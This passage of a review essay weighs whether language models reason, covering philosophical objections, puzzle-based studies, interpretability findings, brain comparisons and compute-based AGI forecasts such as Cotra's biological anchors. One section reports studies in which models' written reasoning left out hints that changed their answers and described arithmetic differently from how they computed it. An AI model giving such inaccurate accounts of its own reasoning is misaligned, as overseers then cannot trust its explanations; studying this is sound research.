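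| Models need far more examples than children do. | A chess master who took ten years to learn plays as well as one who took a year. | The difference is so large that children may learn in another way altogether. |
| Models have no internal model of the world. | This takes only the ability to say what would happen if things were different. | Block's lookup table could do that. |

If we judge reasoning by its results, the answers about bodies and slow learning are good, because neither lacking a body nor learning slowly makes an existing skill worse. The answer about goals is less convincing, because choosing a worthwhile problem is part of a scientist's job and people can be tested on it. Machines' abilities are also more uneven than people's, so an olympiad medal is weaker evidence of a machine's other abilities than of a person's. *Turing cycles* (2026) also criticizes Chen and colleagues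 for slipping from general intelligence to AGI, a term that readers may associate with much more than passing tests.

### Whether knowing the mechanism settles it

In *AI and the human mind*, a later reply in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues treat people and language models as comparable black boxes. We do not fully know how human minds work, and we cannot explain what people do without referring to their intelligence. Engineers built language models, however, and know that they work by statistically predicting tokens. In Vannacci's view, this mechanism is enough to explain what the models do without appealing to understanding or intelligence. He accepts that AGI may be possible, but says that establishing it would require behaviour that the known mechanism could not fully explain.

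Tim Maudlin argued in a comment on Daily Nous that someone who knows how a chatbot came about should be more careful about inferring intelligence from its answers than from a person's. He compared this to looking at an apple in a grocery store. You can normally tell at a glance that it grew on a tree, but a glance would no longer be enough if you knew that many people had spent years making fake fruit.

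Maudlin's advice is sensible, but Vannacci asks for something that no machine could provide. Any machine's behaviour can be fully explained by its mechanism, even if the machine really reasons. If neuroscientists one day explained everything a mathematician does by the firing of her neurons, we would not conclude that she had never reasoned. "Predicting tokens" also describes what engineers trained the network to do without explaining how the network does it. Similarly, a biologist who knew only that natural selection favoured animals that left more offspring would not know whether any of them could count.

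Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, rejects the definition of intelligence that Chen and colleagues start from. He argues that defining intelligence by what it lets people do is too broad, because an imitation could also fit the definition. In the same way, a miner who defined gold as a yellow metal could "prove" that pyrite was gold. Feser defines intelligence as the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason logically from one proposition to another. In his view, skill at mathematics or language follows from this ability, just as water is clear and liquid at room temperature because of its chemical composition. But heavy water is also clear and liquid, and something without the ability to reason in this way could likewise show the same skills.

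Feser thinks we already know that AI is only an imitation. He compares it to stage magic, which never becomes real magic however good the tricks get, because the magician uses sleight of hand. He argues that computers respond only to the physical properties of symbols, never to their meaning. They can seem to respond to meaning because particular symbols usually go with particular meanings, as the letters "love" usually express the idea of love. More training would make the imitation more convincing without making it real.

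This is essentially Searle's argument, and it has the same limits. Neurons also respond only to physical properties, such as voltages and chemicals, so Feser has to explain how people get from these to meaning. He can say that the human intellect is more than the brain, a view he defends in his book *Immortal Souls*, but someone who rejects that view has no reason to treat neurons and computer chips differently. A reader of his post asked whether there was any specific task that computers could never do because they lack intelligence. If there isn't one, Feser's claim is about inner understanding, and a machine could outperform people on every test of reasoning without contradicting it.

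### Changing the question

A teacher can find out whether a pupil has copied her answers by changing the questions slightly. In 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested language models this way on school arithmetic. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, since size makes no difference, but some models subtracted the five smaller kiwis. Such irrelevant details reduced every model's accuracy, by up to 65%. The models had apparently learned that a number in a question is usually there for a reason, which is useful for school tests but a poor substitute for reasoning about the problem.

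In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested models that write out long reasoning before they answer. They used puzzles they could make harder without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a pile of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five discs need 31 moves and ten need 1,023.

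On easy puzzles, ordinary models did about as well as models that reasoned before answering. On harder puzzles the reasoning models did better, but beyond some level of difficulty both kinds failed completely. Near that level, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had room to write more. Giving them the correct procedure did not help much. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, presents these results as further evidence that even reasoning models cannot reliably handle problems unlike those in their training.

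Alex Lawsen replied within days, in a paper that listed an AI model as a co-author. He pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles in the Apple study had no solution, so the models had lost points for not solving them. He also argued that long Tower of Hanoi solutions did not fit within the models' output limits. When he asked for a short program that would print the moves, several models wrote a correct one for 15 discs. But programs for this puzzle are in many textbooks, so the models may have memorized one.

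A later study by Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found evidence for both sides. The models solved river-crossing puzzles with more than 100 pairs of travellers when the researchers used only puzzles that had a solution. On the Tower of Hanoi, the models began to fail at around eight discs even when the researchers let them work in stages, so the output limit was not the only problem.

The Apple researchers did not test people on the same puzzles. Many people who understand the Tower of Hanoi would make a mistake in 1,023 moves, and nobody would say that they had only appeared to reason. The models also failed to follow a procedure they had been given, which counts more against the claim that they reason, since a computer program from the 1960s could have followed it. But the models were from early 2025, and by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra could finish most of the unfamiliar games in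 ARC-AGI-3 in fewer actions than people.

Earlier claims about what such systems can never do have a poor record. *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning* cites a 1960s proof by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert that a network with one layer cannot compute "one or the other but not both". The proof was correct, but networks with more layers can compute this easily. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* cites a more recent paper's claim that no pure language model could correctly complete "Three plus five equals". These mistakes do not show that today's critics are wrong, but they are a reason to ask whether a failure is limited to one model or would occur in every possible one.

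### Written steps and hidden steps

Mathematicians often judge a proof partly by whether it shows that its author understood the problem. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, argue that AI has separated the finished proof from the thinking that used to produce it. A model's output might include a strange but valid proof of a hard result and, elsewhere, the false claim that all odd numbers are prime. Klowden and Tao suggest that for now we can still ask whether the author can coherently explain and defend how the work came about, but this test is useful only if the explanation is true.

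The reasoning a language model writes out often omits something that influenced its answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions along with hints, such as a remark that an expert favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time.

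People also give unreliable explanations of their own reasoning. In the 1970s, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings, which were identical. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but they said they chose it for its quality, and none mentioned its position. An unreliable explanation is therefore poor evidence that no reasoning took place, but it means researchers have to look inside the model to find out how it reached its answer.

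In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the answer while another computed its last digit, 5, and combining the two gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of adding the units and carrying the one. It had learned to describe calculation separately from learning to calculate.

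The researchers also asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found that activity representing Texas appeared inside the model before it answered "Austin". When they replaced this with the activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If it had only memorised that questions about Dallas go with Austin, changing the state should not have produced the right capital for California. In this case the model had drawn a conclusion in two steps, without writing either down, which is the kind of evidence that Block's example calls for. But two steps about American geography are much simpler than a mathematical proof, and the researchers' methods could explain only some of the model's answers.

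### Likeness to the brain

Researchers can also compare a model's internal activity with a person's brain activity. They give both the same sentences, record the activity of each, and fit a formula that predicts the brain activity from the model's. They then test the formula on other sentences. In 2021, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues did this with 43 language models. On one set of brain scans, the best model predicted nearly all of the activity that could be predicted given the noise in the scans. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to predict brain activity better.

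Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues reanalyzed these results in 2024 and found that slow drift in brain activity could explain a large part of them. Because of this drift, two sentences read one after the other produce similar recordings, whatever they mean. If researchers fit the formula on one of these sentences and test it on the other, it can do well just because the two were read close together. A simple measure of closeness in time predicted brain activity better than the language models did.

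Even an excellent prediction would be limited evidence about reasoning, because these studies mostly concern the brain's language areas. Some people with severe damage to those areas can hardly speak or understand a sentence, but can still do arithmetic and solve logic problems. A model could match the language areas perfectly and still lack anything like what these patients use to reason.

A similarity in organisation might tell us more. According to the psychologist Bernard Baars's global workspace theory, proposed in the 1980s, many specialised processes in the brain work separately, and a small amount of information at a time enters a shared workspace that makes it available to all of them. If you notice that your train leaves in ten minutes, you can use that fact to plan a route, walk faster and end a conversation. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language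 Models* (July 2026), Wes Gurnee and colleagues reported a structure of this kind, which they think consists of the internal representations that a model can put into words.

Baars meant his theory to explain consciousness, but a workspace would also help with reasoning, since a conclusion is more valuable if many later steps can use it. Block's machine has no such workspace, because it never computes any conclusions for later steps to use. If other researchers confirm the finding, it will be further evidence that language models do more than retrieve answers. Searle would not be persuaded, because the same workspace could be built out of water pipes, which he thought could not understand anything.

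A machine's difference from the brain is even weaker evidence that it does not reason. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 differently from the way schools teach, but it is still adding, and its method gives the right answer for many sums the model has never seen. Block's Martians could do all their thinking in ways that no human brain does. To show that a machine does not reason, a critic would have to show that its method fails where reasoning would have worked, as happened with Oliver's kiwis.

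## The brain as a yardstick in forecasts

To predict when machines will reason as well as people, some forecasters estimate how much computing the brain does, then work out when engineers will be able to afford as much. In 1988, Moravec put the brain at about 10 trillion calculations a second and expected machines to match human intelligence by about 2010. Supercomputers reached that speed soon after 2000, but nobody had a program that could make them reason like people.

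Later forecasters therefore tried to include the cost of producing the program. For neural networks, this is mostly the cost of training.

### Computing that would match the brain

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, asked how many operations per second would be enough for a computer to do any mental task a human brain can do. He worked for Open Philanthropy, a funding organisation now called Coefficient Giving, and consulted more than 30 experts. The computer would not have to copy the brain's activity, so this is a different question from how much computation it takes to simulate neurons. Carlsmith compares making this estimate to counting the bricks in an old bridge. That many bricks are enough to cross that river, but a better designer might need fewer.

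Carlsmith used four methods and gave most weight to one that counts signals between neurons:

1. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses.
2. A typical neuron fires about 0.1 to 1 times a second, so between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second.
3. A simple model of what one signal does to the next neuron takes about one operation. Allowing up to 100 operations, in case the real effect is more complicated, gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

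The computer must also work out when each neuron fires. At 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s for each of about 10¹¹ neurons, this again takes between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks the computation needed to model the changes involved in learning probably falls within the same range, and that the brain's other kinds of signal add little because most are slower or less precise.

His second method starts with a task that computers can already do. One image-recognition network uses about 10⁹ operations per picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures a second, so the network needs 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to match their speed. Carlsmith supposes that a network as good as a person would need 100 times more, and that the task uses between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain. The whole brain would then be equivalent to 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. He calls these assumptions "very made-up". A similar calculation from models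 of the retina, the light-sensitive layer of the eye, gives up to 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

The third method uses the brain's power use of about 20 watts. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, so even an ideal computer running on 20 watts could do only about 7 × 10²¹ ordinary operations a second. Several of the experts were confident that matching the brain would take far fewer, though the figure isn't a strict limit because the brain may not work by such operations. Carlsmith also mentions estimates based on how fast the brain moves information, which he did not check and which range from 10¹⁴ or less to 3 × 10¹⁷.

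Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the human brain, and gives less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 10²¹, a million times as much. In 2020, a $10,000 chip could do up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and a supercomputer that cost about $1 billion did 4 × 10¹⁷. If his best guess is right, computers fast enough to run a human-level program already existed in 2020, and only the program was missing. He warns that creating it could be extremely, perhaps prohibitively, difficult.

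### Cotra's biological anchors

His colleague Ajeya Cotra used his estimate to forecast when developers could afford to train such a program. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra 2020) is about transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This is a different standard from human-level reasoning, although a machine that could do most people's work would probably meet both.

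Her model first estimates how much computing it would take to train a transformative system with the methods of 2020. It then estimates when someone could pay for that much. For the training estimate, she uses six comparisons with biology, which she calls anchors. Four of them, all except the lifetime and evolution anchors, use this formula:

Training FLOP = F × H × N

F is the computing the system does for each second of experience. For a language model, a second of experience is the three or four words that a person reads in a second. Cotra sets F at about 10¹⁶, ten times her estimate for the brain, because machines tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. H is the horizon, the number of seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the system made it better or worse. N is the number of stretches of that length that training needs, and it grows roughly as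 the number of weights to the power of 0.8. In the three anchors based on a brain-sized network, Cotra expects about 3 × 10¹⁴ weights, close to the number of synapses in a brain.

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that N is also 3 × 10¹⁴. If judging each change takes 30 seconds, as it might for short answers to customers, the total is about 10³² FLOP. If it takes a year, as it might for running a company, the total is about 10³⁸ FLOP. Cotra considered the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty.

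The table lists her six anchors. The weights are hers, and the typical amounts are mostly from a summary by Epoch AI.

| Anchor | Typical training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime: the computing a brain does while growing up | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of seconds to minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome: a network with as many weights as human DNA has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of hours to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
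| Brain-sized network, horizon of weeks to years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution: the computing done by all animals' brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these is enough | | 10% |

The genome anchor relies on human DNA holding only about 750 megabytes. Evolution produced a compact recipe for growing a brain that doesn't specify every synapse, and engineers might find a similar one. Cotra doubted that they could do so quickly, because they would need to know much more about how the recipe works.

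She also lowered the probability of amounts of computing that companies could already afford. She reasoned that if 10²⁴ FLOP had been enough for a transformative system, some company would have trained one and made a fortune. She gave no weight to amounts below 10²³ FLOP and reduced the weight of amounts between 10²³ and 10²⁷. The lower figure is the computing used for AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II.

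To estimate when developers could afford the training, Cotra assumed that better methods would halve the computing needed every two to three years, and that the price of computing would halve about every two and a half years. She expected spending on the largest training run to double every two years after 2025, up to a limit of 1% of the biggest economy's annual output. The model gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, and Cotra chose 2050 as her median estimate.

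### Whether the comparison can give a date

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, rejected this method and expected AI sooner. His main objection is that brains and machines use computing so differently that the amount one needs can't be used to estimate the amount the other needs. The blogger Scott Alexander describes the dispute in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*.

A neuron rarely fires more than 200 times a second, so the brain can take few steps in a row each second and has to do many things at once. A chip can take billions of steps in a row each second. Finding a name in an alphabetical list of a million takes about 20 comparisons if you look at the middle name, discard half the list and repeat. If you have to finish in a single step, you need to compare the name with all million entries at once. A machine may therefore be able to do some of the brain's work with far fewer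 operations.

Yudkowsky also points out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He thinks forecasts based on the brain's computation look more reasonable only because we know so little about how brains use that computation.

But engineers could supply 20 watts long before anyone had a useful neural network, so a lack of electricity clearly didn't hold them back, though a lack of computing power often did. Epoch AI notes that researchers had proposed many of today's successful methods decades earlier, but these methods became competitive only when faster computers arrived. This is a good reason to include computing in a forecast, but it doesn't show that a machine will need the same amount as the brain.

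Yudkowsky's objection about knowledge is harder to answer. The computing needed for human-level AI depends on what engineers know, and nobody can forecast what they will discover. Cotra treats progress in methods as a steady fall in the computing required, but Yudkowsky expects researchers to switch to different methods if the current ones need too much. If he is right, her estimates of the computing needed are more likely to be too high than too low. He also mentions an old joke that AI forecasters always predict success in thirty years, which is how far away Cotra's date of 2050 was when she wrote.

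Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, defends her model in Cold Takes' *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard, but thinks the model is useful for setting rough limits on when AI might arrive. This more modest use suits a model whose estimates range from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹.

### What happened to Cotra's forecast

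Six years later, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander compared the forecast with what had happened. Cotra was roughly right about spending and the price of computing, but she badly underestimated how fast training methods would improve. She expected their efficiency to grow by about 30% a year, but by Epoch's figures it grew by about 200% a year.

Cotra's estimate came mainly from one paper, which found that networks needed 44 times less computing after seven years to match the performance of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. Later research found that methods improve much faster on difficult tasks than on easy ones like matching AlexNet. Cotra had also rounded the estimate down, and said she had spent less time on it than on any other major part of the model.

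Growth in effective compute is the growth in computing multiplied by the improvement in methods. Cotra expected effective compute to grow about 3.6 times a year, but it grew about 10.7 times a year. Over five years, those rates compound to factors of about 600 and about 140,000. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, took roughly 10²³ FLOP to train. Growing from there to 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, the typical amount for a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, would take 21 years at Cotra's expected rate and 11 years at the actual rate.

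By 2022, Cotra had moved her median to 2040. In 2023, Tom Davidson published a version of the model in which AI speeds up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. When John Crox put Epoch's growth rates into Davidson's version in 2025, it gave a date of about 2030.

Alexander also reports that removing every anchor except the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. Even a large error about the brain changes the date only a little. In Cotra's model, if the brain did 100 times more computing than assumed, training would take about 10,000 times more compute, because the network would be larger and would also need more training data. With effective compute growing 10.7 times a year, this adds about four years. The forecast therefore depends more on whether that growth continues than on neuroscience.

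Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's date looked too late, but no new kind of method has replaced the one she was forecasting. Alexander thinks her assumption of smooth, measurable progress has mostly held. Transformative AI has not arrived, so nobody yet knows which anchor, if any, was right.

### Five hundred lifetimes of computing

The lifetime anchor is the easiest to compare with real machines. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain that does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s will have done about 10²⁴ operations by the age of 30. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative, the largest published estimate of the compute used to train an AI system, as of September 2025, was about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for xAI's language model Grok 4. That is about 500 times as much as that brain does in 30 years.

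If engineers could train machines as efficiently as people learn, a system with this much training should reason at least as well as an adult. But in July 2025, Grok 4 solved about 16% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, while human testers averaged between 53% and 60%. So if Carlsmith's best guess is right, a lack of computing did not keep Grok 4 below human performance on these puzzles. Either its training used computing less efficiently than a brain does, or it learned from the wrong experience.

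But the comparison depends heavily on the estimate for the brain. If matching the brain takes 10¹³ FLOP/s, Grok 4's training used as much computing as 50,000 lifetimes. If it takes 10²¹ FLOP/s, the training used only as much as a brain does in six days, and Grok 4 learned a great deal from that little computing. The claim that brains learn more efficiently per operation is therefore much less certain than the figure of 500 lifetimes suggests.

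A comparison with a human lifetime also leaves out what evolution contributed before birth. Cotra notes that babies may already have some grasp of faces, objects and the structure of language, while a network starts with random weights. On the other hand, some of Grok 4's extra training went into learning about law, medicine, chemistry and dozens of languages, and nobody learns all of these by the age of 30.

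Cotra expected that if the lifetime anchor was right, machines would need about 1,000 times the brain's total, or 10²⁷ FLOP. Training Grok 4 took about half of that, but the model has not transformed the economy. This is only mild evidence against the anchor, because 1,000 was the middle of a very wide range.

### Words and watts

People need fewer words to learn language than language models do. The organisers of BabyLM, a competition to train language models on small amounts of text, set a limit of 100 million words, roughly the most that a child hears by the age of 13. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, or about 225 billion words, more than 2,000 times that limit. Meta trained Llama-3.1-405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens, over 100,000 times what the child hears. Cotra calculates that a person reading day and night at normal speed would need about 100 lifetimes to get through GPT-3's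 training text.

LeCun thinks this comparison leaves out most of what children learn from. By his estimate, a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has received about two million bytes a second through the eyes. That comes to roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, about as much data as all the text used to train a large language model, though of a different kind.

But much of what the eyes send is repetitive, since a room looks almost the same from one second to the next. Children who are blind from birth also learn to talk and reason, so visual data can't be essential for either. They still explore the world by touch and sound and find out what happens when they act, which a model trained only on text cannot do. The way children choose their experiences may matter more than how many bytes they receive.

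The difference in energy use between a brain and a machine depends on whether you count running the machine or training it. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and draws up to 700 watts, 35 times as much as a brain. Meta trained Llama-3.1-405B in a data centre on up to 16,000 of these chips, which together can draw 11 million watts, as much as 560,000 brains. The training took about 31 million chip-hours, so the chips used at most 22 million kilowatt-hours. That is about as much as 4,000 brains use in 30 years, at about 5,300 kilowatt-hours each.

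But each person has to grow up and learn separately, while a company can copy a trained model onto as many chips as it can afford. If 4,000 copies did useful work, the training energy per copy would be about what one brain uses in 30 years.

### Learning on the job

A new employee who makes a mistake on Monday may do better on Tuesday and become an expert within a few years. Most language models do not learn this way, because developers fix the weights when training ends. A model can still use information from its current conversation or from notes it has saved.

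The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel uses saxophone lessons to explain the difference. A pupil normally plays, hears what went wrong and adjusts. Suppose each pupil had to leave after her first mistake, and the teacher wrote instructions for the next pupil, who had never touched a saxophone. Nobody would learn to play well from these instructions, however good they became. Patel thinks language models are hard to use as employees for the same reason, even when they do well on single tasks.

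Notes work better for some tasks than for playing an instrument. GPT-6 Astra's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games rose sharply when the software preserved its earlier reasoning, although its weights did not change. It had apparently learned enough about each game to play it well. But those games are short, and nobody has shown that the same approach can replace years of experience in a hospital or a law firm.

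This ability has a large effect on Cotra's estimates. If machines have to learn new skills over months, as people do, developers may need to train them on many examples of doing so, each containing months of experience. This is why her longest horizon leads to about 10³⁷ FLOP. If machines can develop the ability from short tasks, or do without it by keeping good notes, training could take 100,000 times less computation.

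### A barrier or a cost

If brains are merely more efficient than computers, someone with enough money can make up the difference. If Carlsmith's best guess is right and a program exists that reasons as well as a person, one H100 could run it at human speed, provided the program fits in the chip's memory. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost 7 cents an hour, far less than a worker's wage.

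If the program instead needed 10²¹ FLOP/s, running it would take a million of these chips, which would cost roughly $30 billion and use $70,000 worth of electricity an hour. Almost nobody would pay that to replace one worker. But if the price of computing halved every two and a half years, as Cotra assumed, computing that costs $70,000 would cost $7 after about 33 years. The brain's greater efficiency would therefore delay human-level machines, and would rule them out only if computing stopped getting cheaper first.

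A shortage of data could be harder to overcome, because developers can't buy text that nobody has written. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that people had written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, only about 20 times as much as Meta used to train Llama-3.1-405B. They also estimated that developers would use it up between 2026 and 2032 if their models kept growing.

Developers can partly avoid this limit in programming and mathematics, where a computer can mark a model's practice answers, but there is no similar supply of marked examples for comforting a patient or choosing a research topic. If machines need thousands of examples where a person needs ten, they may stay below the human level at such tasks until someone finds a method that learns from fewer examples.

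That would still not be a permanent barrier. The brain shows that a physical system can learn from the amount of data a child receives. Anyone who thinks no machine could do the same needs a further argument, for example that the brain relies on a non-computable process that engineers cannot build into a machine.

### Forecasts in 2026

In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported forecasts from AI experts and from superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047. The institute counted a system as AGI only if it does better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

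The 50% chance of AGI by 2050 assumes that it arrives before 2100, and the experts' median estimate of the chance of that was 80%. Half of 80% is 40%, so the forecasts together imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. A newspaper that reported "experts expect AGI by 2050" would overstate their confidence.

A median also hides how much the experts disagree. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. Most of the forecasts described much slower progress than the heads of AI companies were warning about. Anthropic, for example, predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. A researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gave this about a 6% chance in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic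 predicting AGI by early 2027?*

The AI Futures Project, a group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, forecasts the arrival of what it calls the automated coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). In a later update, the group made its forecasts slightly earlier again.

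Forecasts of an automated coder in 2028 and AGI in 2050 could both be right, because a company might no longer need human programmers while its best system still gave worse legal advice than a good lawyer. The length of the gap between the two milestones depends partly on how much automated coders speed up AI research. If they speed it up a lot, systems that can do the other jobs may follow quickly. If research depends more on slow experiments or on choosing good questions, the gap could last for decades.

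The automated-coder forecast also uses a different yardstick, METR's time horizons, which measure the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete. It estimates how much more effective compute the systems need to reach the required length. Because it measures progress by what machines have done, it doesn't require an estimate of how much computing a brain does. But it assumes that success on METR's tasks is a good guide to success in a real company, where instructions are often vague and nobody has written an automatic test.

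Forecasters have also changed their minds often. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, a post on the LessWrong forum, shows that Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their predicted dates for AGI later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five kinds of expert forecast, finds that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years and that none looks especially reliable.

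### Why LeCun and Marcus expect other methods

LeCun doubts that large language models will lead to human-level intelligence. He thinks planning requires a model of the world that predicts the result of each possible action, and that a machine can't learn such a model well enough from text. Someone carrying a full cup of coffee predicts how the liquid will move without putting the predictions into words. LeCun therefore wants machines to learn from video and other sensory data, by predicting the important features of what comes next and ignoring details such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree.

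He has also argued that language models are bound to fail at long tasks. If each token has a small chance e of taking the answer somewhere it can't recover from, the chance that an answer of n tokens stays correct is:

(1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of 0.1% per token, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of staying correct, and one of 10,000 tokens has less than a 0.01% chance. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the model can never fix a mistake. Models that reason before they answer often fix their mistakes, and METR's time horizons have grown from minutes to many hours. This is good evidence against a fixed error rate, though errors may still build up over weeks of work.

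Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has a different reason for doubt. He thinks neural networks do well on problems close to their training examples but fail unpredictably on others, because they do not reliably learn general rules. In an early experiment, he trained a small network to copy binary numbers using only even ones, which end in 0. A person would see that the rule is to repeat the number. The network copied new even numbers correctly, but when given an odd number such as 1111, it returned 1110. Marcus sees the same weakness in the language models that failed at the Tower of Hanoi, and he wants to combine networks with programs that handle explicit symbols and rules.

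Modern models are much larger than that network, and Astra's results on unfamiliar games make it harder to argue that models fail whenever a problem is new. Many can also write and run ordinary programs, which gives them some of the explicit rules Marcus wants. If this combination is enough, he may have been right about the problem even though it doesn't delay human-level machines by much.

LeCun and Marcus doubt that machines will reach human-level reasoning with today's methods, but neither thinks that only a brain can reason at that level. If they are right, forecasts that extend the recent trends of language models are too early by however long it takes researchers to develop better methods.
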